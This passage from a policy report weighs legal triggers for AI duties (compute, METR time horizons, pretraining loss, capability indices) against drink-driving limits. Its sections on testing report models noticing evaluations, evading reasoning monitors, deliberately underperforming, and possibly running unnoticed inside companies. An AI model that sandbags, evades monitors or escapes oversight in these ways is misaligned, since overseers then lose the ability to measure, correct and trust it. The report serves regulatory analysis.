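People therefore worked about 1.8 times as fast on this task with the newer model as with the older one. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure the total uplift from either model. It also used only one task, which was harmless. Still, the design could suit a regulator, because it measures what people accomplish with a model and can be repeated when a new model appears.

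Uplift is getting harder to measure in ordinary work. METR (2026) explains that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates comparisons of how long each task takes. Using a fixed task and counting only active human time avoids part of this problem.

Cybersecurity tests can measure the danger more directly than biology tests, because testers can give a model a copy of real software and see whether its attack works. But a real target may have staff who notice the attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A test without defenders probably overstates what a model could do to a well-run company and understates what it could do to an unmonitored one.

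### Tests that the best models have outgrown

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. The researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and see which tasks a model can complete. They then fit a curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β is how quickly the model's success rate drops as tasks get longer. A law using this measure would have to specify a success rate as well as a task length. For example, if β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a 3-hour horizon at 80%.

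Researchers can locate a model's horizon, h, only if the model fails enough of the test tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. The set had few very long tasks, and for many of these METR had guessed how long a person would need. This evidence could not show whether Opus 4.6 was above or below a legal trigger set at 20 hours.

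More statistics would not fully solve this. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A legal trigger depends on how capable a given model is, and METR's data measure that less reliably than they measure how fast models improve.

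METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The work is now difficult to mark because a computer can check whether a program runs faster, but someone has to judge whether a research idea is any good.

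According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently clear the bar without being useful. That is a sensible way to grade research, but lawyers on either side could use the ambiguity to dispute a result in court. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

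AI models may do much worse on ordinary work than on tests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from the company's employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons projected from benchmarks at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability score and the companies' tasks differed from METR's.

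Even so, the choice of criterion could matter more than the number of hours. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that pace, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a trigger based on benchmark tasks could apply about 20 months before one based on real work, even if both used the same number of hours.

### Models that hold back, and models that notice the test

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In the simplest example of such a failure, the model refuses to answer because its company trained it to turn down dangerous requests. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of how well the model could have answered. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, its adjusted score is 70%.

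Counting refusals as correct answers protects against underestimating a model, but it makes scores harder to compare. A model that refused all 100 questions would score 100%. A new model may score higher than the last one because it answers more biology questions correctly or because it refuses more often. Testing a version without the refusal training gives a clearer result, although the developer has to make that version available and keep it secure.

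A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "verbalized metagaming", where the model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. In November, its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

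These findings mainly concern how models behave, not how much they can do. Recognising a test doesn't lower a model's hacking score if it still tries its best. A capability trigger is in trouble only if a model recognises the test and deliberately does worse. If a test would otherwise catch 90% of dangerous models, and 20% of those hold back enough to pass as harmless, its sensitivity drops to

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

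These tests err almost entirely by missing dangerous abilities, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. Drunk drivers also try to look sober, but they can't stop their eyes from jerking. Reading a model's reasoning was supposed to provide a similarly involuntary sign, so it is worrying that the newer model was better at evading this check.

### One threshold, several answers

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In early November 2026, people who had studied Anthropic's models gave several different answers about this threshold or an early warning of it.

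| Source of the judgment | Answer |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Models from July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself | The threshold seemed already crossed |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Anthropic's share-sale filing, 10 November | The company had met it, based on expected future models |

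As Zinner points out, both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's general progress. But lawmakers who attached duties to this threshold would have to specify which of the two counts. They would also have to decide whether a forecast can trigger a duty, which in drink-driving law would be like convicting someone based on how much he was expected to drink.

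The measurements were also too imprecise to show whether the threshold had been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range. If a breath test had the same relative error, a driver with a reading of exactly 0.08 could have a true level between about 0.05 and 0.12.

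METR also thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, so other causes may have contributed. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra speed, for example, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the earlier rate, which is less than double. A blood test for drivers doesn't require anyone to work out how much of a driver's impairment came from alcohol and how much from other causes.

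METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which was meant to give early warning of the risk. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

Months earlier, METR (2026) had found the reverse problem in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence showed this. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator that checked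 only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the weak evidence behind it.

### Who runs the test?

Police score drivers' roadside tests, whereas AI developers mostly choose, run and interpret their own tests, and they have a large financial stake in the results. Independent evaluators are the obvious remedy, and companies already use them to some extent, but on terms that would be unusual for evidence in court.

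METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to examine it. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR worked without pay in both cases, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still controlled the access.

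METR had far better access for its later study of AI research at Anthropic, including internal data and staff interviews. But in its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. A court or regulator could read such evidence in private, so secrecy need not defeat a legal trigger. METR also observed that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which may be harder to deal with.

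*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would get deep access to confidential information, and rules would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Of the proposal's four levels of assurance, the first corresponds to the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have some stake in the idea, but they are right that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own duties apply.

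An independent evaluator also needs a standard to apply. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened". A company can use that wording to decide how to protect its own model, but in a lawsuit each side could hire experts who read the words differently.

Courts apply vague standards, such as whether someone took reasonable care, so a capability trigger doesn't need the precision of a blood alcohol limit. But a developer should be able to tell before a release whether a duty applies. A law could make the trigger much easier to apply by naming the tests, the number of attempts, the tools and the passing score. However, developers could then prepare for the fixed test, and it would become outdated as models improved. OpenAI has already replaced old biology tests. The tests may need replacing within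 a year, even though the definition of a dangerous ability can last for years.

### How early should the trigger apply?

Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that duties begin before a model is as dangerous as the law is meant to allow. The size of the margin should depend on the size of the error. Suppose legislators worry about models with a time horizon of 20 hours, and a measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. To allow for an underestimate of that size, they would set the trigger at

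20 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 8.7 hours

This rule would apply only a little earlier than one set at the worrying level of ability, even though less than half that ability triggers it. If horizons double every four months, leading models go from 8.7 to 20 hours in about five months, so the wide margin gives a leading developer only a few months of extra duties. The burden is greater for developers whose models stay between the two lines for years, so the lighter duties should probably begin first.

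Rapid progress also makes old results less useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. At the present pace, a year-long certificate would be nearly useless. Models would need new tests after major changes, not just new releases.

Testing a model only just before release would be too late for some dangers. By then the developer has finished most of the training, staff may already be using the model, and a thief could steal its weights. A capability trigger can apply earlier if the developer tests partly trained versions at set intervals. In June 2025, OpenAI described extra safeguards and testing as its models approached the High level for biology.

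Outsiders can examine unreleased models too. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing, at least on a small scale. A trigger tied to public release would not cover this risk while the models were still internal.

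Earlier testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in began with a test of hacking ability. A law that required such tests would also have to require secure conditions for running them, before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous enough to need those conditions.

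## Would another measurable quantity do better than training compute?

No alternative is clearly better than training compute, though several would correct some of its faults. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms but misses most of what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would stay current, but outsiders rarely know how large that run was. A general capability score is closest to what lawmakers care about, but developers learn it only after training, and it may be a poor guide to a specific danger such as hacking.

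### Pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses as a first step. He reasons that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of that intelligence.

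A model makes a prediction by giving each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of n tokens

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.90, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. This means that, on average, the model's prediction of each token is as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.70, the perplexity would be 2.0.

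Under Pachocki's proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, which could be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's reasoning. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at pretraining losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. Legislators choosing a blood alcohol limit can look up the crash risk at each level, but nobody has a similar table for pretraining loss.

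Whatever those abilities are, they could arrive soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, loss would fall from 0.90 to 0.70 in about 15 months, compared with about nine years at the earlier rate.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and cleaner training data. If a developer finds an algorithm that needs a sixth of the compute to reach the same loss, a compute threshold may no longer cover the model, but a loss threshold will. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Compute is like a count of drinks, while loss is more like a breath test, though one taken partway through the evening, because pretraining is only the first stage of training.

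### Comparing one company's loss with another's

The formula averages over tokens, and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.90. Another splits the same text into 1,800 tokens and predicts the text as a whole equally well. Its loss is

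0.90 × 1,300 ÷ 1,800 = 0.65

A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so for now outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an independent body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. That is probably right, provided the body keeps the texts secret, since a model that has seen a text in training will predict it unusually well.

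### What Kaplan objected to

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He published his company's loss curve and supported shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

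| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose the companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89. The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have barely distinguished GPT-4o from o3, although they are 22 points apart. The three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier had a 10-point gap at nearly equal loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

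A lower bound is still useful to a regulator. A very low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, so a loss threshold might produce few false alarms. Its errors would mostly be misses, and these would become more common as developers improved reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly that would happen. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

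ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

He adjusted the losses for differences in how the models split text into tokens. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75% of the current pace. Ivanov is not sure that it is. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown could well be smaller. On the other hand, some open models improve by learning from the outputs of stronger closed ones, which leading developers can't do because they have no stronger model to learn from.

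Ivanov also tested an objection to OpenAI's figures. Newer models train on more code, so a loss measured on code might exaggerate their progress. His results changed little whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could manipulate the number. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer builds a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so the logarithm makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but subtler ones exist, such as training on data that makes the measured loss worse, or training the model to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. Auditors would have to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see how well it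 could predict the next token.

Alcohol limits and compute thresholds are harder to evade than a threshold based on loss, because lowering the measured quantity usually lowers the danger too. By contrast, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that worsening the loss figure could have almost no downside.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and 凤凰网 reports that it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A loss limit could therefore make new models a little less capable but somewhat more dangerous. Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements", which would reduce the problem if they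 covered reinforcement learning. He listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea.

Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of discovered but unused methods an overhang. Capability could then jump if a company broke the agreement or had its methods stolen. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit because the benefit of the extra time could outweigh the harm from a later jump, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

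Overhang is mainly a problem for a limit that stops development. A law could instead use loss as a trigger, requiring a safety assessment for any model below a certain loss but still allowing the developer to train it. Companies would keep using their new methods, and little overhang would build up. They would still have a reason to manipulate the figure, but a weaker one, because they would be avoiding an assessment rather than a ban.

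### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A simpler fix keeps compute as the measure and lets the threshold move. For example, the law could cover every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models this rule would cover compared with fixed thresholds:

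| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative and the count for the relative threshold is yearly, so the difference is smaller than it looks. At 15 models a year, the relative threshold would cover about 60 from 2025 to 2028. But the number of new models above a fixed threshold grows every year, while the number above the relative threshold stays about the same, so a regulator could plan its staffing much more easily with the relative threshold.

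To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute developers would use, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their central case. They assumed developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

A rough calculation shows why the relative count is so stable. Let T be the total compute spent on training released models in a year. Suppose that the largest run uses 20% of T, and that the average model within a factor of ten of it is 30% as large. The number of models in that range is then about

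0.9T ÷ (0.3 × 0.2T) = 15

T cancels out, so the number of models covered stays the same however fast total compute grows. That number does depend on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run used 40% of the total instead of 20%, the rule would cover only seven or eight models.

The forecast is from April 2025, and some of its inputs now look doubtful. Kumar and Manning relied on outside estimates of training compute, which Anthropic's later disclosure showed were too high for some models. If developers keep getting more capability from less compute, fewer models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP than forecast. Kumar and Manning's database also includes only notable models, which biases the counts downwards, especially for models far smaller than the largest.

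A moving threshold would be hard to apply for the same reason. Leading companies seldom publish their compute totals, so a developer planning a training run might not know whether its run would be within a factor of ten of the largest. A regulator could collect the totals confidentially and announce a threshold each year. That would work for developers in its own country, but the largest run might take place in another country.

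One company could also raise a relative threshold for everybody. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the law would cover models above 5 × 10²⁵. If somebody then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and models between the old and new thresholds would no longer need safety tests. It would be like setting the alcohol limit for drivers at a tenth of the highest level police had found that year. A relative threshold makes sense when a regulator wants to examine the newest abilities, because nobody yet understands them. It makes much less sense for a known danger, since a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a larger model appears.

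The rule could instead compare models by performance. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI scores rise by 16.6 points a year. With a top score of 170, the definition would therefore cover models scoring above about 153. A model trained with very little compute would qualify if it performed well enough. But the cutoff would rise by about 17 points a year, so the rule would stop covering older models that were still dangerous.

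### Rules based on the developer

A law can also regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of judging each model. SB 53 does this in part with its revenue test. Looking at companies makes sense because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, risk also comes from a developer's security, its decisions and how its staff use unreleased models. A careless company could lose control of a model that a careful one would handle safely, and testing the model wouldn't reveal the difference.

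Revenue is easy to verify, since companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors, but it is only indirectly related to capability. A large software company could exceed a revenue threshold by selling office software while training only harmless models.

Spending on AI research and development should be a better guide than training compute, because developers spend heavily on experiments before the final training run. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research and produces a leading model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the model, but a spending threshold of $1 billion would cover the company, including models it used only internally. The company's duties would not depend on how it trained the model or counted the compute.

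Spending on AI research would be harder to count than revenue. Accountants would have to decide whether to include the chips a company rents to its customers, the salaries of engineers who work on both AI and other products, and the cost of data the company already owned. A company could also divide the work between affiliates to stay under a threshold, unless the law added their spending together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

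A spending rule would also miss anyone who gets a dangerous model cheaply by using research another company paid for. A small firm could distil a leading model, remove the safeguards from one that anybody can download, or use stolen weights. Developer-based rules therefore suit duties that depend on size and organisation, such as protecting weights and controlling internal use. They can't replace a rule about dangerous models that applies to everyone.

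Drink-driving law combines the two approaches when it sets a stricter alcohol limit for commercial drivers. The limit depends on who is driving, but police still have to measure the driver's alcohol level.

### Limits on research compute

Another proposal would regulate how a company divides its compute between different kinds of work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies regularly disclose this division and let an independent auditor check it. Companies would then cap the share used to make models more capable, and the paper discusses a cap of 15%.

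Each company would log every job on its chips, convert hours on different chip models into a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that check for misuse, and 4% on other research, and leaves 7% idle. To meet the cap, it would have to move about half of its total compute to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

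The effect on progress would be smaller than the cut in compute. In the formula for research progress discussed earlier, progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.45. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% would then leave progress at

(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 52%

of its previous rate, with the same researchers. The cap would also become less strict over time, because it limits a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grew by a factor of 4.1 in a year, the growth rate that Kumar and Manning project for AI as a whole, 15% of the new total would equal

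0.15 × 4.1 ≈ 62%

of the old one, almost as much as the company spent on capability research before the cap. This fits Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They consider a year most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put stronger rules in place.

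Most of the disputes would be over how to sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count work as capability research if it improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they have no precise definition. Their broad category prevents a company from labeling most of its research as safety work. But it also gives companies a reason to cut safety research that improves capability, such as teaching models to follow instructions more reliably.

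A cap on research compute would slow the arrival of dangerous models but would not identify them. A company could stay under 15% and still train a dangerous model, and the cap would not affect models that already exist. The disclosures could be useful even without a cap, because an audited log of every job would make it much harder to evade the other rules by hiding a training run.

### A general capability score

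Kaplan's alternative to a loss limit includes the most concrete proposal for using a capability index. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track the finished model's score on an index such as the ECI, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results for models that outsiders can't use.

He connects this with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An index could help to decide which models count. If the best previous score were 170, the delay would apply to any new model scoring above 170. An index would suit this rule because a company can test a finished model during the delay, before its own researchers rely on it. An index score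 comes too late for duties that have to begin before training, such as securing the computers.

A general index has a great advantage over loss or compute because it reflects everything that contributed to the finished model. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation should all raise the score if they make the model more capable.

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans about seven points, or five months of progress at 16.6 points a year, so it would be unclear whether a trigger set at 155 covered this model. The score also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Someone has to add harder ones as models improve, and a company close to the trigger would have a reason to dispute each addition. A company that wanted a low score could also test its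 model with poor tools or too little time to reason.

An average can also hide the ability that a law is about. Take a simplified index that averages ten tests. One model scores 70 on all of them. Another scores 75 on nine and 25 on the tenth, which measures hacking:

(9 × 75 + 25) ÷ 10 = 70

The two models have the same index score, but one is far better at hacking. The ECI uses a more sophisticated method than a simple average, but any single number loses this kind of detail.

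Abilities tend to improve together, which makes the problem less severe. Some of the forecasting methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested depend on this, because they use a general measure of ability to predict how well models will do as agents. A regulator can use such a forecast to estimate when a new hacking ability will appear. The forecast is less useful for judging one model, because the developer may have trained that model heavily on security work or left that material out.

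How much this matters depends on the danger. Automating AI research takes broad competence in programming, planning and judging results, so a high general score is probably a fairly good warning. A general index would give poor warning of the specialised biology models discussed earlier, which might score close to zero on it and still be dangerous. Even for automating AI research and evading monitors, Kaplan wants separate measurements alongside the index.

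## When is a proxy accurate enough, and for which legal consequence?

A proxy is accurate enough when the harm it prevents outweighs the harm its false alarms cause, and both depend on what the law does to the people it flags. A compute threshold could be wrong about nine in ten of the models above it and still be a sensible way to choose which to test, but a blood limit that was wrong about one driver in five would be too inaccurate to justify a conviction. Since no other measure of AI models is clearly better than compute, the legal consequence lawmakers choose may matter more than the measure they use.

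### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Legislators settle what a rule such as "Do not drive with a BAC of 0.08 or more" means before anyone drives, whereas a court works out afterwards what a standard such as "Do not drive while impaired" means for a particular driver.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out in advance where the line should be. Using a standard costs more, because each driver has to guess how a court would judge him and each court has to work out the line for itself. People are also more likely to follow a rule, because they can more easily find out what it requires.

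Rules therefore pay off when the same situation comes up often. Suppose the research behind a blood limit costs $50 million and the limit cuts the cost of arguing each case by $500. The research pays for itself after 100,000 cases, which a large country can reach within a year. Suppose equally expensive research on an AI threshold saves $500,000 per model. It would pay for itself after 100 models, which would take almost seven years at 15 leading models a year, and the threshold would be out of date long before then. On cost alone, a precise rule is much harder to justify for AI models than for drivers.

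A rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. Many of these errors come from the rule's simplicity, which Kaplow separates from the question of whether a law's content is set before or after people act. Legislators can therefore add detail to a rule without turning it into a standard. The lower alcohol limits for young and commercial drivers add such detail, as did the separate threshold for biological data in the revoked US executive order.

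AI laws often combine rules with standards. In the EU, a rule (the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold) helps decide which developers have extra duties. One of those duties, to assess and reduce systemic risk, is a standard.

### Working out the cutoff

Let p be the probability that a driver or model is dangerous, given what the authorities know. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

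expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of doing nothing = p × C_FN

Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle that a program sorting cases into classes should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If missing a dangerous model costs 99 times as much as testing a harmless one, the cutoff is

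1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%

If convicting an innocent driver is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, it is

10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

The ratio of ten comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It is a moral judgment, and courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt. The cutoff would be 83% with a ratio of five and 99% with a ratio of 100.

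The predictive value is the figure to compare with the cutoff, because it is the chance that a flagged case is dangerous. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, only about 8% of those above the compute threshold were dangerous. That is well above the 1% cutoff for testing, so it makes sense to test every model above the threshold. But it is far below the 91% cutoff for punishment, so nobody should punish a developer based on the threshold alone.

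In the Norwegian police records, 97% of drivers with the highest alcohol levels were clinically impaired, compared with 55% of those with the highest THC levels, so only the alcohol figure passes the 91% test. A driver just over 0.08 is a harder case because he may show no clinical signs. Convicting him may be a mistake if the law punishes impaired driving, but it probably isn't if the law punishes exposing other people to extra risk, since drivers at that level crash roughly two to four times as often as sober ones.

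For light duties, such as testing or reporting, C_FN should include only the harm that the duty would have prevented. Suppose that testing a model costs $1 million and that a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage if nobody stops it. If a test always led to prevention, the cutoff would be about 0.1%. If it did so only one time in ten, testing would prevent $100 million of damage on average for each dangerous model, and the cutoff would rise to about 1%. If no official reads a report, it prevents no harm, so even a very accurate proxy could not justify requiring it.

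### What happens when someone crosses the line

Washington's THC law attaches the heaviest consequence of the rules compared here. A driver with 5 ng/mL or more of THC in his blood within two hours of driving is guilty, even if he was fit to drive. Douglas Fraser wanted the state's supreme court to ask whether lawmakers could reasonably believe that this level shows impairment. The state wanted it to ask whether they could reasonably believe that the limit makes the roads safer. Whitener (2022), in *State v. Fraser*, chose the state's question, which is far easier to answer with a yes. Fraser also had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the law was unconstitutional, and the legislature was free to pick a side where scientists disagreed.

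The decision therefore settles whether Washington may have such a law, but leaves open whether the limit meets the more demanding test of being accurate enough to convict people fairly.

One of the court's arguments is a good reason to keep a driver off the road for the evening, but a weaker reason to give him a criminal record. Whitener cited a study in which people drove no worse 30 minutes after using cannabis but significantly worse after 80 minutes, when their THC levels had already fallen. A driver with a high reading may therefore be about to become impaired.

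Colorado also uses 5 ng/mL, but with a different legal effect. Supporters of a per se law spent three years trying to pass one, according to a witness from Colorado whose testimony openparliament.ca published. A state commission had also recommended one. Colorado Department of Public Safety's *Establish a "Per Se" Violation for Driving Under the Influence* records that the legislature passed a "permissible inference" instead in 2013. The judge tells the jury that it may infer from the reading that the driver was under the influence, which the witness called "a nudge to the finder of fact". The defence can present any evidence to the contrary, and the jury can reject the inference.

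A jury that takes this seriously needs a good deal of other evidence. Suppose the blood result leaves the chance of impairment at 50%, or odds of one to one. A chance of 91% means odds of ten to one, so the other evidence has to be ten times as likely to come from an impaired driver as from a fit one. Failing the roadside tests falls far short. In the San Diego cannabis trial, 81% of people who drove badly failed them, but so did 64% of people who drove normally:

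0.81 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.3

A failed test would raise the chance of impairment only to about 56%. The case would have to rest mainly on evidence of how the person drove, as a case about dangerous driving should.

Colorado's alcohol rules are more finely graded. Under *Driving under the influence*, in the Colorado Revised Statutes, courts presume that a driver at 0.05 or below was not impaired by alcohol. Between 0.05 and 0.08, a jury may infer that he committed the lesser offence of driving while at least slightly impaired by alcohol. At 0.08 he commits an offence whether or not he was impaired, though he can argue that the test was faulty, for instance by calling witnesses who saw no sign of drunkenness.

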